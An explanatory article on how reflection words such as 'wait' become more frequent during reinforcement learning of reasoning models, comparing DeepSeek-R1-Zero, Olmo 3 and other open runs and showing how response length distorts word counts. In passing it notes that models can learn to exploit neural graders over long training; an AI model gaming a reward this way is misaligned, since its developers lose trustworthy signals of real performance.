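# The rise of reflection words such as "wait" during reinforcement learning of reasoning models

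## How reasoning models are trained and how a word is counted along the way

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. If asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, it might write: "There are 20 numbers and their average is 10, so the sum is 200. Wait, the average of 1 and 20 is 10.5. The sum is 20 × 10.5 = 210." "Wait" is used here as a reflection word, which is a word or phrase that signals that the model is re-examining its work. Other examples are "hmm", "recheck" and "let me double-check".

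Reflection words do not always lead to a correction. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, includes a trace in which the model derives a formula, writes "Wait, that seems too simplified", rechecks its steps and finds nothing wrong.

In some training runs, reflection words such as "wait" become much more frequent as training goes on. DeepSeek saw this in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and took it as a sign that the model had learned to reflect. Whether that is right depends partly on what text the model had trained on before reinforcement learning, and partly on how one counts the words.

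### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is unusually well documented because its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate weights. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

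Mid-training comes next, a shorter stage on a smaller, selected mixture of data, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than the final stages. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, say it aims to strengthen chosen abilities, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, while keeping the general ones.

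Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as pretraining. Roughly 8% of the mixture consists of synthetic reasoning traces, text in which another model works through a problem. The developers included them to prepare the model for later reasoning training. In their test of an intermediate version of the mixture, a model trained with both the traces and instruction data averaged 50.7 on their benchmarks, against 48.8 for one trained with neither.

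A further stage extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is the base model, which has been through pretraining and any mid-training but not fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Despite its name, a base model may have trained on more than raw text from the web and books. Olmo 3's base model, for example, had trained on more than 8 billion tokens of worked reasoning. Outsiders can't check whether the same is true of many other base models because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, the open-weight models used in most open reinforcement learning research come without their pretraining or mid-training data.

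Fine-tuning on traces uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but applies it to problems paired with complete reasoning traces. Another model usually writes the traces, in which case the procedure is also called distillation. To build DeepSeek's set, for example, Guo and colleagues took a checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run, had it write several responses to each problem, and kept only the correct ones. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the whole set, going through it two or three times. A model trained this way learns to reproduce the traces token by token, so if they are full of "wait", it will learn to write "wait" too.

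In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions instead of learning to copy a trace. An automatic check compares each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, runs the code against test cases. Correct solutions earn a reward. DeepSeek added a second reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depends on the content of the reasoning.

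DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to turn these rewards into changes to the model's weights. For each problem, the current model writes a group of solutions, sixteen in DeepSeek's runs, and the check scores them. GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group and adjusts the weights to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. If all sixteen score the same, the model learns nothing from that problem. Each adjustment of the weights is called a training step. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each using 32 problems and therefore 512 solutions.

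This procedure does not look for the word "wait". It scores each solution as a whole, and every token in a successful solution shares the credit, whether or not it helped. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study that traces the word through the training histories of open models, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) infer that a marker which often precedes a useful re-check becomes more likely wherever it appears in successful traces, even where there was no error to find. A word that never appears in the sampled solutions is not directly reinforced, however useful it might have been. So a great deal depends on whether the starting model already writes "wait" occasionally.

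### Three routes to a reasoning model

Zero-RL is reinforcement learning that starts directly from a base model, without fine-tuning first. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case. Guo and colleagues skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit what the model could discover, and because the answers people write for fine-tuning often leave out explicit reflection and checking. Zero-RL also makes it easiest to trace where a word comes from. The model copies no outside solutions after the base model stage, so if the finished model writes "wait", either the base model could already produce it or the model picked it up during reinforcement learning.

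Other developers stop after fine-tuning on traces, as DeepSeek did with its six smaller models. These models can be strong reasoners without any reinforcement learning of their own, though the traces they learned from came from a training run that used it.

The remaining route is fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek went through this sequence twice to train DeepSeek-R1 itself. Olmo 3 Think also took this route, with preference tuning between the two stages, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Because a model trained this way has already learned a style of reasoning from examples before reinforcement learning begins, a high count of "wait" at the end doesn't reliably show which stage it came from.

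Olmo 3 is useful partly because Ettinger and colleagues took two of these routes from one base model. They trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, but for Olmo 3 Think they fine-tuned the base model before reinforcement learning. The two models share pretraining and mid-training, so a difference between them cannot come from those stages.

### Reading a word's history from checkpoints

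A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints mainly to resume after a crash or pick the best version, but each one is also a working model that can answer problems. If researchers give a series of checkpoints the same problems, with the same prompt and sampling settings, they can count a word in the answers to track how its use changed during training.

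Kou and colleagues did this with MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. For the zero-RL run of Olmo 3, they drew two solutions to every problem from the base model, from each of seven checkpoints between step 100 and step 1,900, and from the final model, for a total of 9,000 traces. They did the same for checkpoints from pretraining and mid-training. The 7-billion-parameter model got only about 0.1% of the problems right at the end of pretraining and 35.7% after mid-training, but even the early checkpoints write text in which words can be counted.

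Most companies release only the finished model, sometimes with its base model. Comparing the two shows whether the word became more common, but not when, or which training stage was responsible if there were several. A series of checkpoints narrows the change down to a stage or a range of steps, but does not identify the documents from which the model learned the word. A series also normally records a single training run, so the error bars on a curve of the word's frequency cover only the randomness in sampling answers. A second run of the same recipe (the algorithm, settings, prompt template and data) might produce a different curve.

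### Four ways of counting

A study must first choose its keywords, the words it will count as signs of reflection. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, list seventeen forms, including "recheck", "rethink" and "try again", but "wait" alone made up about 97.2% of the matches they found in DeepSeek-R1's output. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) lists thirteen, including "but" and "however", which also appear in many sentences that don't re-examine anything. Software that splits text into tokens may treat "Wait,", "wait" and "WAIT" as unrelated items, so Kou and colleagues search the finished text and accept every variant.

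With the list settled, there are four common units.

*Total occurrences* is the raw count of listed words across all responses sampled at one point in training. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, counts fifteen words this way at each training step.

*Occurrences per response* is that total divided by the number of responses, which gives the average number of times the word appears in a solution.

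The share of responses with at least one listed word ignores repetition, so a solution with one "wait" counts the same as a solution with forty. *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models* reports this share beside its totals. It also compares the accuracy of responses with and without such words, because frequency alone does not show whether reflection helps.

A word's *rate* is the number of times it occurs per 1,000 generated tokens. Kou and colleagues use this measure throughout and treat a word as nearly absent if its rate is below 0.05, or one occurrence in 20,000 tokens.

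The choice of unit matters because responses often grow longer during reinforcement learning. Those of DeepSeek-R1-Zero lengthened steadily throughout its training. Suppose a model writes "wait" at a constant rate of 2 per 1,000 tokens, and that training lengthens its average response from 500 to 3,000 tokens. For a sample of 100 responses the four units then give the following. (The third row assumes that occurrences fall at random through the text and that responses are of equal length.)

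| Unit | 500 tokens per response | 3,000 tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Total occurrences | 100 | 600 |
| Occurrences per response | 1 | 6 |
| Share of responses with at least one | about 63% | over 99% |
| Rate per 1,000 tokens | 2 | 2 |

The first two units show a sixfold rise, and the third goes from a majority of responses to nearly all of them. Yet the model is no more likely than before to write the word at any given point. Its responses are longer, and longer text contains more of every common word, including "therefore" and "equals". The count per response is accurate, since the longer solutions do contain six times as many instances of the word, but it is poor evidence of a new habit.

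The same issue affects comparisons between problems. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* finds that the average number of reflection words rises with problem difficulty in several model families. Harder problems also usually have longer solutions, and an average count cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of length.

A change in a word's rate is harder to attribute to response length than a change in its count. Kou and colleagues follow one MATH-500 problem through three checkpoints of the Olmo 3 zero-RL run, in traces of 2,162, 2,022 and 2,764 tokens. "Wait" occurs 10, 16 and 36 times, or about 4.6, 7.9 and 13.0 times per 1,000 tokens, so the extra text in the last trace explains only a small part of the rise in the count. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to shorten responses, counts seven keywords per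 token and finds that their rate can also fall as responses get shorter. Shorter text alone would have lowered the count without changing the rate.

A rate pooled over all tokens gives long responses more weight than short ones, and a few responses that repeat "wait" until they reach the length limit can raise it. Kou and colleagues partly addressed this in several comparisons by also computing the rate on finished responses only. They also computed rates per response and per 1,000 words, and the models and checkpoints ranked in the same order each time.

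Researchers give three competing explanations for the rise in reflection words. DeepSeek attributes it to reinforcement learning, during which the model learns to re-examine its work. Others argue that base models already write these words before reinforcement learning. A third view is that the words come from training data, through mid-training or fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and that reinforcement learning only changes how often they appear.

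## The view that reinforcement learning brings the words out

DeepSeek's evidence comes from R1-Zero. Its better-known model, R1, is a poor test of this view because some of the traces used to fine-tune it may have contained reflection by design. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company tried several ways of collecting the first set of traces, including prompting models for detailed answers with reflection and verification, and having people polish R1-Zero's outputs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an independent study of R1's traces, found that "wait" and "alternatively" often open a passage in which the model reconsiders an earlier assumption. It cautions that such humanlike patterns may be due in good part to data curation and fine-tuning. That explanation doesn't apply to R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning.

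### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek rewarded only correct answers and formatting. It chose not to use a neural network to grade responses, because models can learn to exploit such graders over a long training run. This choice also makes the source of "wait" easier to identify, since a neural grader might have preferred text that sounds careful and rewarded R1-Zero just for writing the word.

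The prompt template told the model only to reason first and then give the answer, with each part between its own markers. DeepSeek deliberately left out any request to reflect or to use a particular strategy, so that it could observe how the model developed without such instructions.

Two other choices allowed the model's style to change more. Algorithms of this kind usually include a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. In PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, the penalty accumulates token by token. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the report that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek argues that this can keep responses from growing longer, and that GRPO avoids the problem by handling the penalty separately. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of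 the trained model from time to time, which let the model move a long way from the base model over thousands of steps.

After 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with an average of 37.8% for human participants. The largest gains came on hard problems. On the most difficult of the five levels of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%, while on the three easiest levels it quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. According to DeepSeek, the training rewarded the model for solving problems without specifying how, and the model learned on its own that spending longer and revisiting earlier steps helped.

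The best-known evidence is a single trace, which DeepSeek calls an "aha moment". The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. An intermediate checkpoint squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation in x, and then writes: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation.

Before the interruption, though, the model had correctly derived the equation x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0, and the restart begins by squaring both sides, as the first attempt did. The hard part is solving that equation and discarding the false roots that squaring introduces. The published extract ends before then, so it shows that the model writes that it is reconsidering, but not whether this helped.

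### From one trace to a word count

In the January 2025 preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, the main evidence for reflection was this trace and a curve of rising response length. The preprint contains no count of reflection words, and its only appendix covers contributions and acknowledgements. DeepSeek added the keyword figure in revision, and it appears in both the later preprint and the *Nature* supplement. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down its humanlike descriptions of the model and added detail about the training data in response to the referees. It is unclear whether a referee also asked for the count. The revision also changed the meaning of "aha moment". In January it meant the moment in the trace, but the later version characterizes it by a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during training.

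To choose which reflective words to count, three experts each made suggestions and then merged them into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The total count rose gradually during training to between five and seven times its initial level. DeepSeek took this to suggest that reinforcement learning plays a key role in producing long reasoning.

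"Wait," by contrast, was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek inferred that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. Response length is a much bigger problem for the total than for the "wait" curve, so the two need separate treatment.

### The ten-word total and response length

The figure in the *Nature* supplement plots raw counts. Its vertical axis runs to 14,000 for the ten words together and to 1,400 for "wait", and DeepSeek did not divide either count by the number of tokens. If every point covers the same number of responses, the change in the rate is the change in the count divided by the change in average length. DeepSeek's text describes the growth in length only loosely, as from hundreds of tokens to thousands, so the result depends on what one assumes:

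| Growth in average response length | Final rate of the ten words, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 to 2.3 times |
| 5-fold | 1.0 to 1.4 times |
| 7-fold | 0.7 to 1.0 times |
| 10-fold | 0.5 to 0.7 times |
| 20-fold | 0.25 to 0.35 times |

If responses grew tenfold, for example from 500 to 5,000 tokens, the ten words would have become 30% to 50% less frequent per token, even as their total rose. The rate certainly increased only if responses grew less than fivefold. DeepSeek's 5- to 7-fold rise is therefore compatible with a model that used these words less often per token at the end of training than at the beginning.

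The list is also very broad. "But" and "however" join contrasting statements of every kind, "evaluate" is a routine word in mathematics, and "check" and "error" are common in discussions of code. Even a real increase in the rate might therefore have little to do with reflection. Counting neutral words such as "therefore" in the same responses would have been a useful comparison. If their counts had also risen five- to sevenfold, longer responses would be the obvious explanation.

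Judging by the two axes, "wait" made up roughly a tenth of the matches at its highest spikes and almost none early on, so the other nine words account for nearly all of the gradual rise.

It is also hard to tell how common "wait" became, because DeepSeek does not identify the responses it counted. If each point covers the 512 responses of one training step, 1,400 occurrences average about 2.7 per response. In a related run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek generated responses in batches of 8,192. If each point covers a batch of that size, 1,400 occurrences average about one for every six responses. The occurrences could also be concentrated in a few responses, since twenty responses that each repeat "wait" seventy times would produce the same spike.

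### The spike in "wait" and the longer limit

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in response length and accuracy to this change. The spikes in "wait" began after step 8,000, at nearly the same point in a run of more than 10,000 steps. The January preprint had described the growth in response length as "not the result of external adjustments", which does not fit the last fifth of the run.

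A higher limit could produce more "wait" simply because responses that used to stop at 32,768 tokens can now continue. If nothing else about the model changes, each response can at most double in length. If the model also writes "wait" at a constant rate, the count can at most double too. That seems too little to turn occasional use into large spikes. The count could grow more if the rate rises later in a response. The responses that reach the limit are probably the ones in which the model is stuck, and a stuck model may write "wait" far more often than usual.

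The new limit also affected which solutions could earn a reward. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer gets nothing for accuracy. With the limit doubled, some long solutions full of rechecking that would previously have been cut off would earn a reward, and GRPO would make the words in them more likely, including "wait". Reinforcement learning would still be responsible for the increase, but the timing would come from DeepSeek's decision to raise the limit, not from a stage of development that the model reached on its own.

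A second run with a fixed limit could distinguish between these possibilities. DeepSeek reports no such run for R1-Zero, which took 512 GPUs about 198 hours to train. The company released the base model and the finished R1-Zero but not the checkpoints in between, so other researchers can't recount the reflection words at each stage of training.

DeepSeek's data are good evidence that longer responses don't fully explain the rise of "wait". If the model had written "wait" at a constant rate while its responses steadily lengthened, the count would have climbed steadily from the start. Instead, it stayed close to zero for thousands of steps while the combined count of all ten reflection words was already rising.

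Comparing the two curves gives the share of "wait" among the ten words, which does not depend on the number or length of the responses as long as both curves cover the same ones. That share rose from almost nothing to about a tenth, so the model's choice of words did change. "Wait" was already appearing between steps 4,000 and 7,000, so the new limit can't have started the change, though it may have amplified it.

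Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, doubts that the model was re-examining its work when it wrote the word. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, he calls it strange to conclude that the model learned something about the process of reasoning from training that also rewards tangents and dead ends. His objection doesn't count against the evidence that the word became more common.

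### What the base model had already seen

Although "wait" was "nearly absent" from R1-Zero's responses, it may have appeared often enough for reinforcement learning to build on. By step 8,000, the model had trained on about 4.1 million of its own solutions (8,000 steps of 512 each). If only one in 100,000 contained "wait", the word would have appeared in about forty of them. Even before other researchers tested DeepSeek-V3-Base directly for reflection words, DeepSeek's own account of the training data made it plausible that the model used some.

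According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model's training data was ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic text added on purpose. Some of the web pages, however, contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models, and DeepSeek accepts that the base model may have learned from these indirectly. It also says that the large amount of mathematics and code in the data exposed the model to a significant volume of reasoning traces. DeepSeek believes this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the best. Scientific American reports that when referees asked about OpenAI's models, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from them, but acknowledged that the base model had taken in whatever AI-generated text was already on the web.

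"Wait" probably did not come from the OpenAI answers. DeepSeek gives the base model's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, so the answers on those web pages must have come from earlier models. DeepSeek observes that non-reasoning models rarely reflect or backtrack. OpenAI also kept o1's reasoning traces private, as Marjanović and colleagues note. If the base model did pick up the habit from its data, text in which people work through problems seems a more likely source.

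To rule out exposure to reasoning models, DeepSeek also applied about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, according to the *Nature* supplement, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself through large-scale reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy can improve without reasoning models' traces in the training data. But DeepSeek reports no word counts for it, so it doesn't show whether "wait" would appear under the same conditions.

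Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve AIME results in DeepSeek's early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. The models' responses grew longer but tended to become repetitive, and the extra length did not make their reasoning more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more, and it advises other researchers to start from large, capable models. Kambhampati similarly says in Science News that the method needs a base model that is already a decent guesser.

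DeepSeek's position is therefore more moderate than the "aha moment" suggests. It writes that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard problems, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can unlock it. On this account, reinforcement learning draws out a base model's existing potential for reflection, which would be consistent with the model occasionally writing "wait" before reinforcement learning began.

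## What open training runs recorded at each checkpoint

In the months after DeepSeek's January 2025 preprint, other groups ran similar training on smaller models and published their methods in more detail. Several tracked the frequency of reflection words from step to step, which DeepSeek had not yet done. The words became more common in many of these runs but not all, and the words that increased varied from run to run.

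*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *SRPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) both started from the base model Qwen2.5-32B, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* also trained smaller versions. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same recipe to ten base models. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used logic puzzles instead of mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on a single problem to see how little data is enough. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Song and Zheng, 2025) first trained a model to reason well and then to reason briefly.

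| Run | Starting model | Algorithm | Words | Unit | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models | PPO | "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively,", "however," | Average length of correct responses with any of the words | Up, faster from about step 680 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Modified GRPO | Three groups, for rechecking, hesitation and exploration | Responses with any word from the group | All three up |
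| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Modified REINFORCE++, an alternative to GRPO | "check", "verify" and others, each on its own | Frequency of each word | Slowly up |
| Wang and colleagues, one problem | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | "rethink", "recheck", "recalculate" | Responses with these words | Up, mostly after about step 1,250 |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,209 problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | The same three | The same | Slightly down |
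| Song and Zheng, second stage against first | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO variants, the second with a reward for brevity | Fifteen, including "check", "verify", "recheck" and "wait", plus "python" | Total occurrences | "Re-check" down, "python" up, others unchanged |
| Zeng and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | GRPO | "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry", "however" | Proportion | Low and flat |

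All but one of the starting models in the table belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so the curves are weak evidence about other models. Groups that saw a rise may have been more likely to plot one. None of the papers clearly reports a rate per token, so differences in response length complicate nearly every comparison.

### Gradual rises

Zhang and colleagues, a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, trained first on mathematics for 840 steps and then added programming problems. Like DeepSeek's, their prompt template does not ask for reflection. For each of three groups of words, they counted the responses that contained at least one word or phrase from the group. The groups were rechecking (including "recheck", "rethink" and "double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe" and "aha") and exploration (phrases such as "another way" and "hold on"). They saw little checking early in training,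 and then all three counts rose gradually.

The hesitation curve is the hardest to interpret because, like DeepSeek's ten-word total, it includes "but", which often doesn't signal reflection. The group containing words such as "recheck" is better evidence of reflection because those words have few other uses, although longer responses would raise its curve too.

The type of training problem also seems to matter. When Zhang and colleagues trained only on mathematics, responses grew longer and the model re-examined its steps. After training only on code, the model wrote short answers with little explicit reasoning, even for mathematics problems. Training on a mixture of the two lengthened responses to a limited extent. This comparison is based on response lengths and sample responses, and does not include a separate keyword count for each type of training.

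Xie and colleagues trained a model on puzzles about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. They started from a model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so this was not zero-RL, though they report that the corresponding base model trained in almost the same way. Over the first 1,800 steps, "check" and "verify" became more frequent without a sudden jump. The model already showed some reflection and verification at step 10, which suggests that the starting model was capable of both. Xie and colleagues conclude that there was probably no single "aha moment".

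They also tracked words unrelated to checking, which provide a useful comparison. "Let's" became more frequent, and Chinese words began to appear in English responses. Average response length rose from 500 to 2,000 tokens in the first 1,000 steps. The longer responses could account for part of the increase in "check", "verify" and "let's", but not for the appearance of Chinese words.

Responses with certain Chinese words generally earned lower rewards than those without them. Harder puzzles may have caused both the language mixing and the lower rewards, so the Chinese words were not necessarily harmful. Still, they became more common during reinforcement learning without any sign that they helped, and the same could be true of a reflection word.

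### Rises and falls that follow response length

Hu and colleagues plotted the average length of correct responses that contained at least one of their five reflection words. Throughout training, these responses were longer than the average response, which they interpret as the model using more "thinking time" to reach correct answers. They did not plot how many responses contained the words.

A long response is more likely to contain any given word. Suppose that half of a model's responses are 500 tokens long and half are 1,500, and that "however" occurs at random about once per 1,000 tokens. Responses that contain "however" would average about 1,160 tokens, compared with 1,000 for all responses, even though the word doesn't make any response longer.

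Around step 680, the reward, the average response length and the average length of correct responses with reflection words all began to rise faster. The two lengths would probably rise together anyway, because the second covers a subset of the responses in the first. Hu and colleagues also read responses from before and after that step and found reflection more pronounced in the later ones, but they give no count. "Wait" probably accounted for little of that increase, since Kou and colleagues found only 4 instances in about 2.4 million tokens from the finished 32-billion-parameter model.

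The single-problem experiment is a better test of the link with length because responses grew longer in one run and shorter in another, both from the same starting model. The problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. Wang and colleagues filled each training batch with copies of it, then counted "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" in the model's answers to six mathematics benchmarks. (In the text, they describe the count as the number of responses containing these words, but in the curve's caption they describe it as the number of words.) The base model already used these words, and they became more common mainly after about step 1,250, close to when responses to the training problem grew much longer. When Wang and colleagues trained on 1,209 problems instead, responses became shorter and the reflection words slightly less common.

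Both kinds of training raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, so at least for this small model, more frequent use of the three words was not necessary for the improvement. It is less clear whether scores and word use rose at the same time. With the sail problem, the average score across the six benchmarks rose by only 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, so most of the gain came before the words became much more frequent. With a geometry problem instead, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, so the gain and the increase in word use may be connected.

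Another possible cause of the additional reflection words is a general broadening of the model's vocabulary. Wang and colleagues included a term in the training objective that encourages varied output, and the model's output became more varied at about the same time as its responses grew longer. By step 1,860, its reasoning on the sail problem mixed correct working with unintelligible text in several languages, although its benchmark answers remained readable.

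To shorten responses, Song and Zheng gave solutions a small bonus for brevity in their second stage, but only on problems where every sampled solution was correct. Responses became 20% to 23% shorter across five benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.1%. "Re-check" became less common and "python" much more common, and the counts of the other keywords did not change. Song and Zheng suggest that the model may have learned that writing code is a more efficient way to verify a result.

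The model probably did not have to discover this from scratch, because Xie and colleagues had tried the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for their puzzles and found that it had a strong tendency to write Python. The rise in "python" also mixes verification with ordinary calculation. In one of the two examples that Song and Zheng print, the model uses code to verify an answer it has already worked out, while in the other it uses code to calculate the answer.

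If the number of responses stayed the same and each became 20% to 23% shorter, the keywords with unchanged counts rose by 25% to 30% per token. But the number of responses probably changed. Song and Zheng describe each set of counts as covering 1,558 questions tested 11 times, yet the totals they give, 14,022 and 15,580 responses, match 9 and 10 times. Small changes between the two sets are therefore weak evidence that keyword use changed.

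### Reflection without the listed words

Zeng and colleagues argue that keywords are only weakly related to reflection and verification. For their main results, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o read the responses and label four behaviours: *backtracking* (dropping an approach after noticing an error), *verification* (checking intermediate results), *subgoal setting* (dividing a problem into smaller steps) and *enumeration* (working through all the cases). They plotted the share of responses with each behaviour on a set of olympiad problems.

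The ten models changed in different ways. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% of responses to about 50%. Verification and enumeration became three to four times as common in DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The two smallest Qwen2.5 models mainly learned to set subgoals. Mistral-7B-v0.1 rarely showed any of these behaviours during training, and many of its longer responses were incoherent and mixed languages.

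Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed these behaviours often from the start, and the frequency changed little. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who started from the same 32-billion-parameter base model and saw little checking early on. However, the two groups used different methods to identify the behaviours, one relying on a language model's labels and the other on a list of words.

Zeng and colleagues compared keyword counts with labelled behaviours for DeepSeek-Math-7B. Their seven keywords remained rare and barely changed in frequency during training, while the labelled behaviours became substantially more common. Many of the labelled responses they read contained none of the keywords. In one, the model introduces its checks with "Let's check", which is not on the list. On this evidence, a model can learn to check its work without writing "wait", and a keyword count would miss it.

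The examples also give reasons to doubt the labels. In one response that counts as verification, the model finds the angle between two lines from a dot product and the lengths of two vectors. Zeng and colleagues describe this as recalculating intermediate results, but the model calculates each quantity only once in the printed response. In another, the model writes "Let's check" before considering the next number in a sequence for the first time. GPT-4o had instructions to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours, which may have encouraged generous labelling.

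The keyword count also has problems. Zeng and colleagues present one response as backtracking without any of the keywords, but it contains "Let's try again" after an answer fails a condition, and "try again" is on their list. They also call the keyword measure a proportion without specifying whether it is a share of responses or of words. A share of words would look low and flat in almost any model. Even in the Olmo 3 trace with 36 instances of "wait", the word makes up only 1.3% of the tokens.

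Response length also affects the labels. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200 within 80 training iterations, and a longer response has more chances to include at least one behaviour that GPT-4o would label. The increase in checking may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

### Emergence reported from examples

Two other reports describe reflection as emerging during reinforcement learning but do not count it. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B from almost 0% to 50% accuracy on AIME 2024. They plot response length, reward and two measures of how varied the model's output is, but not how often reflection words appear. They write that the model almost never checked or reflected on earlier steps at first but clearly did so later.

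Yu and colleagues' evidence is one response to a geometry problem about the volume of a tetrahedron. Partway through, the model writes "wait a moment, let's rethink" and returns to the angle between two planes. This shows that the trained model could write such a phrase, but not how often it did. Yu and colleagues also do not report how many early responses they examined before concluding that reflection was virtually absent. The example should therefore not count as a measured increase in such phrases.

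The other report concerns a much larger model. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied zero-RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, which has a trillion parameters, about half as many again as R1-Zero. After the first stage of training, the model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. They describe five behaviours as emerging spontaneously:

- humanlike remarks, such as expressions of frustration and self-praise
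- structured formatting, with numbered steps
- self-verification
- parallel reasoning, in which the model tries several approaches to one problem
- "context anxiety", in which it gives up on a long solution and guesses

Tang and colleagues illustrate each behaviour with one or more quoted responses. They do not count reflection words by training step or report how often any such word appears in the base model. They write that the model "frequently" makes humanlike remarks but give no figure. "Wait" appears in two quotations. One begins "Wait, but I might have a brain fart here". In the other, the model writes "Wait" after finding the volume of liquid in a tank, then reviews an earlier integral and confirms that it was correct.

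Tang and colleagues report that their 104-billion-parameter model needed a hand-designed reward to guide it towards self-verification and structured formatting, but their trillion-parameter model did not. This suggests that scale matters, but they do not report how often either model verified its work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Factors besides correctness influenced the model's style. For harder problems, Tang and colleagues had another language model compare each response with a reference answer, and careful-sounding text might have affected its judgments. Between two stages of reinforcement learning, they also took solutions from the first stage, shortened them, removed repetitive checks, and fine-tuned the base model on the results. They do not say which stage produced each quoted response, so some may come from a model already fine-tuned this way.

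Their experiments also give direct evidence that responses can grow longer even when more reflection isn't needed. During training, responses to easy questions kept getting longer even when the model already answered them correctly. On the smaller model, doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but barely improved the reward. Responses grew when the training objective weighted every token equally, which gives long responses more influence, and stayed flat when it weighted every response equally. A raw count of reflection words could therefore rise because of how the objective weights tokens.

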